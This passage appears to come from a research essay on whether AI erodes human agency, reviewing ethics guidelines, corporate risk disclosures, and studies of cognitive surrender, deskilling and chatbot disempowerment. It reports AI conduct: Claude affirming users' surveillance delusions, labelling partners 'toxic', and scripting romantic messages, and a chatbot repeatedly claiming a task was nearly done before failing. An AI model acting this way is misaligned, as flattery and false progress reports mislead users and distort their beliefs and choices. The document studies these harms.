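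Other guidelines also separate human oversight from human autonomy. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared about twenty prominent sets of guidelines and recorded which issues each covered. Twelve covered human oversight, control or auditing, and seven covered human autonomy. Half of the twelve did not mention autonomy.

Efforts to improve oversight may even reduce the user's agency. NIST suggests that collecting data on how often and why people overrule AI systems could be useful. The data would help show whether a system is working, but if the recruiter had to justify herself only when she rejected the filter's advice, she would have a good reason to accept it. NIST seems aware of the problem, since it calls for more research into how far people have the power and incentive to challenge an AI system's output.

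Hattab's argument is stronger if we read it as a complaint about whose control the frameworks protect. All three provide for human control of AI. The NIST framework assigns most of that control to organisations, the OECD members mostly do not say who should have it, and only the EU group says much about what users should be able to understand and do.

### Whether people neglect agency in practice

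A framework can mention agency and still have little effect on what researchers and companies do. Counts of ethics principles give a rough idea of how prominent agency has been. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents containing ethical guidelines for AI. They found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68 and privacy in 47, but freedom and autonomy in only 34. Even that figure overstates the attention paid to agency, because they counted mentions of consent, choice, liberty and empowerment under the same heading. A document that only asked companies to obtain consent before using people's data could have been among the 34.

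Newer counts are not much clearer. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several systematic reviews of AI principles. In a review of 200 guidelines, one of the six most common themes combined autonomy with freedom, democratic values and "technological sovereignty", which usually means a country's control over its own technology. A review of 93 documents listed freedom and autonomy among its eight main principles, and a review of 36 listed human control of technology. Two others, of 27 and 70 documents, each found agreement on only four principles, which included neither autonomy nor human control. Agency in some form is common in these lists, but less common than transparency or privacy, and reviewers group it with different things.

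Liu and colleagues suggest one reason why technical researchers paid less attention to human agency. Starting from the EU guidelines, they reviewed research on six dimensions of trustworthy AI, including safety, fairness, explainability and privacy. Human agency and oversight was not among the six. They said it was just as important but left it to a closing section on future directions, because there was little literature on it, especially on computational methods. In 2021, researchers had algorithms for protecting privacy and reducing bias, but far fewer for protecting a user's agency. The main strength of the trustworthiness approach is that it names properties people can check, but this also means that researchers tend to put off studying properties that are hard to check.

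The best recent evidence about companies comes from *Unmitigated?* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (October 2026). They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They gathered 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages in which a company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then checked every classification. The definition of "loss of human agency" was broad, covering both the handing of key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce people's control and might leave them feeling disempowered or mentally enfeebled.

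| Risk | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | Estimate for top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Transparency and interpretability | 19% | 7.3% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% |

Only four of the top 100 companies acknowledged loss of agency. All four were in the information sector, which includes software, media and telecommunications. None of the 21 finance and insurance companies did, although lenders and insurers routinely make decisions about people. The estimate of 0.4% for the top 1,000 means that Saeri and colleagues found none in their random sample of smaller companies. Each company in that sample represented nine, so a single acknowledgement would have raised the estimate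 to 1.3%. Their confidence interval extends up to 3.1%, which is still very low.

This supports Hattab less strongly than it first appears to. Companies talked about the standard concerns of trustworthy AI, such as bias and privacy, and hardly ever about people losing control, but they were just as quiet about other serious risks. A separate panel of 272 experts had judged dangerous capabilities, competitive races between developers and the concentration of power to be among the most severe risks. Four of the top 100 companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged the other two. Across all the risks, the experts' severity ratings had no clear relationship with the number of companies that acknowledged each risk. Thirty-two of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risks at all.

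So whatever explains the silence about agency probably explains much of the silence about other risks too. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report the risks that threaten their own finances and neglect those whose harms fall on other people. This explanation fits loss of agency quite well. An applicant can sue over discrimination, and a data leak can bring a fine. But if a recruiter gradually stops making her own decisions, her employer may notice only that she is getting through applications faster.

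The study also cannot show how much companies care about agency or what they do to protect it. A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or publish a statement and do nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew their sample, and the documents date from early 2026 or before. Some categories also overlap. Overreliance, for example, includes harm to people's autonomy, so a company's concern about agency might have been counted there.

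A more serious difficulty is that the figures cover risks, while the OECD and NIST mostly treat human control as a safeguard. A bank that promised to have a person review every loan its software refused would help protect its customers' agency, but it would count as acknowledging loss of agency only if it also named that risk. Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported taking some measure against AI risks. Saeri and colleagues hoped to match these measures to the risks they addressed, but few companies gave enough detail, so nobody can tell from the public record how many of the measures protect anyone's agency.

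## Whether people keep their own judgement and skill

Companies' silence about agency would matter less if people who used AI kept thinking for themselves. Chatbot users can always ignore the answer they get. If that choice were enough to protect people's judgement, Hattab's argument would apply mainly to systems that give users no way to step in. Researchers have begun to test this by letting people decide whether to consult an AI and watching what they do when it is wrong.

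### Following wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, looked for what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but stays in charge of the reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and registered their predictions in advance. Participants were given seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

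In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. A third worked alone. The rest had ChatGPT on the same screen and could use it as much or as little as they liked. They did not know that hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer about half the time, on puzzles chosen at random, and the right answer otherwise. It gave a short, confident explanation either way.

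People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Chatbot users who received more wrong advice were not reliably less confident.

Reports of this research give two figures for the share of wrong answers that people accepted, 80% and 73%. The 80% comes from the first experiment, while the 73% pools all three, including one in which some participants earned money for right answers and became more sceptical. Both figures count only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* omits this condition and gives the 80% as if it applied to everyone. Participants in the first experiment opened the chat on 53% of the puzzles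 with faulty advice, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles with faulty advice.

Even 42% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so the fall in accuracy from 46% to 31% is a fairer measure of what the bad advice did. Shaw and Nave also count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, although someone who thought hard and made the same mistake would look identical in their data. They fit the results into a theory that treats AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Think* that this theory faces significant challenges, but the results don't depend on it.

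The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. Without the chatbot, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those without the limit. A reliable chatbot therefore more than made up for the lack of time, but a faulty one left hurried people less accurate than those who worked under the same limit without it.

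In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, and accepted right advice slightly more often too. People can evidently judge advice better than they usually do. But Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so it is unclear which helped. Many jobs offer no such feedback. The recruiter, for example, will probably never find out whether a candidate her filter rejected would have been good.

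People who said they trusted AI more were misled more. In the first experiment, among participants who had opened the chat, those whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow a wrong answer. The trust result is a reason to be wary when a framework lists public trust among its goals, since people who trust AI in general seem to check a particular system less.

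### How often the AI has to be right

Whether people gain or lose overall from such a chatbot depends on how often it is right. Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which its advice is right. Using the rounded figures of 71%, 31% and 46%, people with the chatbot do as well as people working alone when

71*p* + 31(1 − *p*) = 46

which simplifies to 40*p* = 15, so *p* = 0.375. On these figures, average accuracy rises once the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time. An AI that was right 90% of the time would bring average accuracy to 67%.

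The same sum works for the third experiment. The table uses unrounded results, which put the break-even point for the first experiment slightly lower.

| Participants | Unaided | With right advice | With wrong advice | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

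The figures for how well people did without the chatbot in the third experiment are rough, since each person solved only one puzzle unaided. They still suggest that when people do well on their own, the AI has to be better to be worth consulting.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way. They might well check it less, and then wrong advice would do more damage. But even if people got every puzzle wrong that the chatbot got wrong, the break-even point in the first experiment would rise only to about 65%. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, which is a bigger problem. If a doctor's AI helps her with many easy cases but misleads her on a fatal one, her average accuracy may improve while her patients do worse.

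On tasks like these, a reasonably good AI makes people more accurate on average, but that doesn't show that they keep their agency. Someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would get about twice as many puzzles right as people working alone, even without understanding any of the answers.

A better test of a person's agency would be how much more often they reject wrong advice than right advice. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, a gap of 13 percentage points, so they could tell the two apart a little. In the third, the gap was about 8 points for people without payment or feedback and about 35 points for those who had both.

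Someone who cares mainly about results could reply that choosing a reliable adviser is itself an exercise of agency. Shaw and Nave partly agree, saying that surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system may be best. But their participants could not know beforehand how good the chatbot was, and many deferred to it anyway. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that surrender can improve accuracy but "shifts agency to AI", and that people should think about where they are willing to accept this. Nave, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), says the goal is for people to gain when the AI is right and not to lose when it is wrong. He describes this goal in terms of results, but unless the AI never errs, reaching it requires people who can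 tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

### Knowing when one does not know

A person who doesn't know an answer can still use her judgement by declining to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI changes how willing people are to do this. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, that people rarely write about online, because a language model was likely to make up an answer. The model they used was wrong almost every time.

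In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Because people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. The researchers measured confidence in only one experiment, where it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

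Marcoccia and colleagues then offered some participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. In an experiment where participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question, those with access to AI asked for its advice less often, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2%, while people without AI who faced the same payments declined 41%. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity for it. The payments show that people could use their own judgement more than they had been, but closed only a small part of the gap between people with and without AI.

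The last experiment tests the effect of free choice most directly, because the advice appeared on the screen whether or not people asked for it. With no money at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, much as it had when the advice was optional. Being free not to consult the AI therefore gave people very little protection. Most consulted it anyway, asking for advice on about five of the six questions in the earlier experiments where advice was optional and there were no payments.

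People also misjudge how well they have done with AI when its advice is good. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024, since published in *Computers in Human Behavior*), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT available. They got about 13 right, roughly three more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had got about 17. In a second experiment, 452 people still overestimated their scores when offered a bonus for estimating them correctly. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. Most had pasted in the questions and accepted the AI's answers, though the AI scored higher by itself than they did with it.

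People working alone also overestimate their performance, and the weakest performers do so most. With ChatGPT, strong and weak performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts, and people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a problem for agency because feeling unsure prompts people to check an answer, and these participants had lost much of that cue even though their results had improved. The experiment provides less evidence about free choice, since everyone with ChatGPT had to consult it at least once per question.

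### Whether a rigged chatbot exaggerates the harm

The fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% shows what happens when the AI is nearly always wrong, and is not an estimate of how AI affects people in daily life. People do not ordinarily use chatbots that someone has set up to fail, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of their six film questions correctly.

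The researchers had a good reason to rig the advice, however. When advice is good, an observer cannot tell whether someone follows it because they have judged it to be good or because they have stopped judging. Wrong advice makes the difference visible. These experiments therefore give some evidence of what people do when an AI fails, but they don't measure how often it fails.

People might behave differently with a better AI. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. People who have seen an AI make very few mistakes may check it even less. But a good AI's remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions its users could not have answered either, in which case they would lose little by following it. The rigged chatbots failed on puzzles that nearly half of people could solve alone, which made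 the damage larger.

The low stakes may also have exaggerated the effect. Marcoccia and colleagues paid a basic fee of 30 pence, and few people would put much effort into a film quiz for that. Fernandes and colleagues' results are less open to these objections because their study used ordinary ChatGPT and offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment. Participants did better with AI but still could not tell how well they had done.

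### Losing a skill

Someone who judges AI advice well may judge it less well after months of letting the AI do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without this kind of AI, either before or after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way. According to the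 review, differences in the patients or the season might also explain some of the drop, because the doctors were not randomly assigned to use the AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same thing in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Inexperienced doctors found such a growth in 31.9% of procedures before the AI period, 39.5% during it and 36.3% after it. Experienced doctors stayed at around 27% or 28%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant gain or loss of skill in either group.

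Differences between the two studies may explain their different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured them without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues think any loss may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it enough to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors were gaining ordinary practice for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss.

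The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate decline. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth could have fallen by up to 24%, and three of the six did worse after using the AI than before. Other studies provide some evidence against a lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection over three years, although doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better work later, but it studied only six doctors. The evidence that AI erodes experts' skills currently comes mainly from one observational study. Even a loss that lasted only while the AI was in use would matter, since most hospitals that adopt it will keep it.

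### Never learning it

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% difference, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

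Getting people to work without AI was difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of the programmers assigned to the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar loss among 55 students. Immediately after writing a program, 85% of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any of it. Students who cannot remember any of their code are likely to struggle to explain or change it.

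The largest study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), covers mathematics homework. It analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems on ALEKS, an online learning platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but they have to solve a graph problem by moving points on the screen. Over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and hardly changed among ten-year-olds. College students also sped up on word problems in unsupervised placement tests, but not in supervised ones.

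On a smaller set of supervised test questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Students who had previously got 60 out of 100 right would now get about 53. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%, and the researchers inferred AI use from the pattern rather than observing it. Still, the odds of a correct answer rose in unsupervised tests, which is hard to explain if the students had simply become worse at mathematics or the questions had become harder. The students knew less even though their work had improved, and nobody had rigged their chatbots.

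Some experiments have found that using AI does not harm people's skills, or even improves them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays and learned about as much as those who did not. But the review also covers trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance and worsened later unaided work by about 0.42 standard deviations.

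These results differ less once we look at how people used the AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mainly to people who asked it to explain things, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it. In the larger set of trials, the harm was mainly to people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, four who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write their code but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%.

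Groups this small provide little evidence. The participants also chose how to use the AI, and people who want to understand something are likely both to ask for explanations and to learn more. Participants likewise chose whether to ask for help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

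*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI although only one of them has learned anything. An employer or teacher cannot easily tell from the work which one has learned. Yao suggests using supervised contests without AI to tell them apart.

People can lose a skill without losing agency. Most people who use a calculator have become slower at long division, but few are less able to run their lives. The loss matters more when people need the skill to notice that a system has gone wrong, or to carry on without it. The programmers' weakness at finding errors is therefore more worrying than their lower overall scores, because programmers who rely on AI to write code have to be able to find its mistakes. Researchers have long called this problem the irony of automation. Similarly,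 if the recruiter learned the job by approving shortlists, she may never have read enough ordinary applications to recognise a good one that her software rejected.

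## What everyday use does to people's agency

The experiments on wrong advice and lost skill used puzzles, code and homework, which have right answers. But many questions people bring to chatbots, such as whether to leave a husband or confront a manager, have no answer that anyone can mark as correct. To find out whether AI has weakened someone's agency in these decisions, researchers have to look for something other than mistakes. Two groups tried this in 2026, and their findings seem to conflict. One, led by a researcher at Anthropic, searched conversations for signs that a chatbot was displacing people's own beliefs and values. The other, led by researchers at Google, visited people in their homes and offices and heard that chatbots had made them more capable.

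### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

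Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which distorts her beliefs. Or she might know what the forest is worth but absorb from a conversation, without noticing, the view that economic needs should come first, which distorts her value judgement. Or she might see the facts clearly and keep her own view, but ask an AI to write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment misstates her position, her action no longer expresses her values.

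This is closer to autonomy than to agency. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who acts effectively on values she acquired through manipulation is not empowered. Their first condition also overlaps with what defenders of trustworthy AI already ask for. For example, people can object to a chatbot describing a forest as scrub because the description is inaccurate, without relying on a theory of agency.

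They hold that deference disempowers people only if it leads them to false beliefs, judgements that are not their own, or actions that go against their values. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone else's authority, without necessarily being disempowered. On this view, if software picks the same eight applicants the recruiter would have picked, she has lost nothing, provided she is not mistaken about what it did. Hattab would say she has lost something, because she could neither understand nor direct the choice.

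Sharma and colleagues say much the same about skills. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing any power over her life. A lost skill matters only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, to judge it by her own values, or to act on them.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone, because transcripts rarely show what a user really values or what she did after the chat. They compare this to a doctor, who has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls which medicines he can take and much of what he knows about his own health. Whether she disempowers him depends on whether she acts in his interests as he sees them. Similarly, a user who keeps asking Claude what to do about her marriage creates potential for distorted action,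 even if Claude's advice is what she would have decided anyway. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the transcript contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

### How often it happens

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

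| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user relies on the AI for moral judgement in general |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

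Moderate and severe cases made up at most about 2% of conversations. They were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health (about 5%) than in those about software development (below 1%), which accounted for about 40% of use. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs.

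In some of the worst conversations, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", and they came back with more elaborate suspicions. It distorted beliefs more by agreeing with what users already thought than by inventing falsehoods. It also called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them, and users returned for the next message.

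Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. Sharma and colleagues found distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, and no distorted value judgements. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later told it "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot, and they may not notice when their values have shifted.

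The figures for potential could be wrong in either direction. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so Claude could still have rated a moderate case as severe. Severe cases are so rare that if Claude wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in a thousand as severe for beliefs, the false alarms alone could account for every severe case it reported. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They studied only one company's chatbot and looked at each conversation separately.

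Anthropic's summary describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along with it. That fits the transcripts, in which people asked "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" and seldom argued with the answer. The description is also convenient for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and it fits some users better than others. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and conversations with more vulnerable users more often had the potential to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues think safety should come before empowerment for people in immediate danger.

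### Approval and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to users' beliefs, values or actions. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. People who had come to hold false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

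This could be a problem because developers use human preferences to train chatbots. If people like being told what to do, a chatbot trained to please them may learn to do that. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model, which helps steer training by predicting which answers people would like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. So the preference model did not strongly push Claude towards such replies, but training Claude with it would not have removed them either. The high ratings may also reflect a real wish to hand over a decision, which the researchers themselves say is not necessarily disempowering.

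The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the increase continued for several months, which a release alone would not explain. People were also rating more conversations about personal subjects, though the share rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or they may have had fewer basic mistakes to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of what they rated. Sharma and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude itself was becoming more disempowering.

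### Feeling more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025. The researchers recruited daily chatbot users, but the 51 also include at least one friend or relative who joined an interview and did not have to use chatbots daily. The main participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then talked to the researchers for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve people gave a further interview.

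Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, but they studied people's perception of this ability, a broad feeling of being capable. This feeling differs from the sense of agency in Didion and colleagues' experiments, which was the feeling of having caused a particular outcome.

Participants most often said AI had strengthened their agency, and Beacock and colleagues sorted the gains into five kinds. Instrumental agency is getting tasks done, as when a man photographed a broken door for AI because he did not know the name of the part he needed. Cognitive agency is thinking clearly and forming opinions. Affective agency is understanding and managing one's emotions. Relational agency is dealing with other people, and one woman in Singapore said AI's help with emails and meetings had earned her more respect from male colleagues and better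 pay. Structural agency is navigating and influencing institutions, as when the father of an autistic son learned enough to judge whether clinicians knew their subject. Participants reported fewer structural gains.

Serious errors did little to put participants off using AI. Rhonda (names are pseudonyms), who owns a small business, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it. AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Sal, a medical student, was equally unmoved when AI gave him investment advice based on an invented figure. He said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

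Beacock and colleagues conclude that models based on trust are no longer enough to explain how people use chatbots. Those models draw heavily on Bonnie Muir's 1980s work on people operating much simpler machines. In these models, people will not use a machine much unless it is reliable, and trust builds in stages as the machine performs well and falls when it fails. Participants instead described an early surge of enthusiasm, after which failures made little difference. They weighed the possible consequences of an error against how capable the chatbot made them feel, which Beacock and colleagues interpret as a shift from judging the machine to judging themselves.

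The interviews support a narrower conclusion. The researchers looked for people who used AI every day, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. Some participants also seem to have trusted AI in the ordinary sense of relying on it despite the risk of failure. Teddy, a salesman, would accept a small chance of error when a mistake would have minor consequences for him, which is close to what an advocate of calibrated reliance would recommend.

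The study also does not count against trustworthiness as a goal, because it examines why people use chatbots, not whether chatbots are trustworthy. If people keep using a product that fails them, its maker has less reason to fix it, so outside checks on reliability matter more.

The study also had a small sample and relied on self-reports, so it cannot show how common the gains are or whether AI caused them. Google funded the research, employed several of the researchers and sells its own chatbot, though 40 of the participants mainly used ChatGPT. The most important doubt, which Beacock and colleagues acknowledge, is that some of the gains may be illusory or may last only while people have the AI. Some participants shared this worry. Travis, who was delighted with AI's help in his data analysis, caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and thought he was "getting dumb".

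### Whether both can be right

Angela, one of the New Yorkers, shows how the two studies might describe the same person. She was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She talked to a chatbot about her grief, her diet, a man and trouble at work, and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Beacock and colleagues report that she had some of the largest gains in perceived agency in their study. Sharma and colleagues' method might well have flagged some of the same conversations, since it looks for people who rely on an AI's judgment of a partner or ask it what to do next.

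Whether Angela gained agency depends on whether her partner was as she and the chatbot described him, and whether she would make the same choice again after more thought. Neither study could establish these things. If both are true, the chatbot helped her act on an accurate view of her life. Otherwise, she was acting on a mistake while feeling just as capable. The above-average ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs suggest that such mistakes do happen, and that the people making them may be slow to notice.

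The studies also had similar findings about who is most affected. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives and little support used AI for the widest range of problems and felt the largest gains. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used it for lesson plans and emails and felt only that he got more done. Among the Claude conversations, those with more vulnerable users showed more potential for disempowerment and more signs that it had happened. People with few other sources of help may therefore benefit most from a chatbot while also being most at risk of harm from it.

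A rate per conversation is a poor guide to how many people are affected, because that depends on how the cases are spread across users. If severe distortion of beliefs occurred at random in 1 in 1,300 conversations, someone who had a thousand conversations a year would have a slightly more than even chance of experiencing it at least once that year. But the cases are almost certainly not random, and a small number of users in trouble may account for most of them. If so, most of Beacock and colleagues' participants could be right that AI had not harmed them.

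Other evidence on Claude suggests that people usually stay in charge of its work for them. A Stanford University laboratory studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, using summaries of usage data that Anthropic made available to outside researchers (Anthropic, 2026). In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output before using it. In more than half, people delegated something consequential, so they were not keeping the important decisions to themselves. People varied in how well they understood the output, which matters if agency includes understanding.

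Delegating a lot to AI can be a sign of expertise rather than weakness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. They typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Experts can delegate more because they can say what they want and recognise whether they got it.

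The effect on people's later capacity is less clear. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up, a year later, on a five-week experiment from 2024 in which one of two groups became more attached to an AI, but neither reported becoming more dependent. Five weeks is short, and people who are growing dependent may not notice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which people had twelve conversations with an AI about personal problems. When the AI flattered them, interacting with other people felt like more effort and was less satisfying. This is relevant to Angela, who said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". A chatbot might help someone deal with the people in her life now but make her less inclined to turn to them later.

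Personal gains also did not give participants more say over larger matters. Many expected AI to cause job losses or isolation and felt they could do nothing about it. Elsa, a German actor and writer, described "a feeling of powerlessness". Social scientists usually assume that people who exercise agency also reshape the institutions around them over time, but Beacock and colleagues saw little sign of that.

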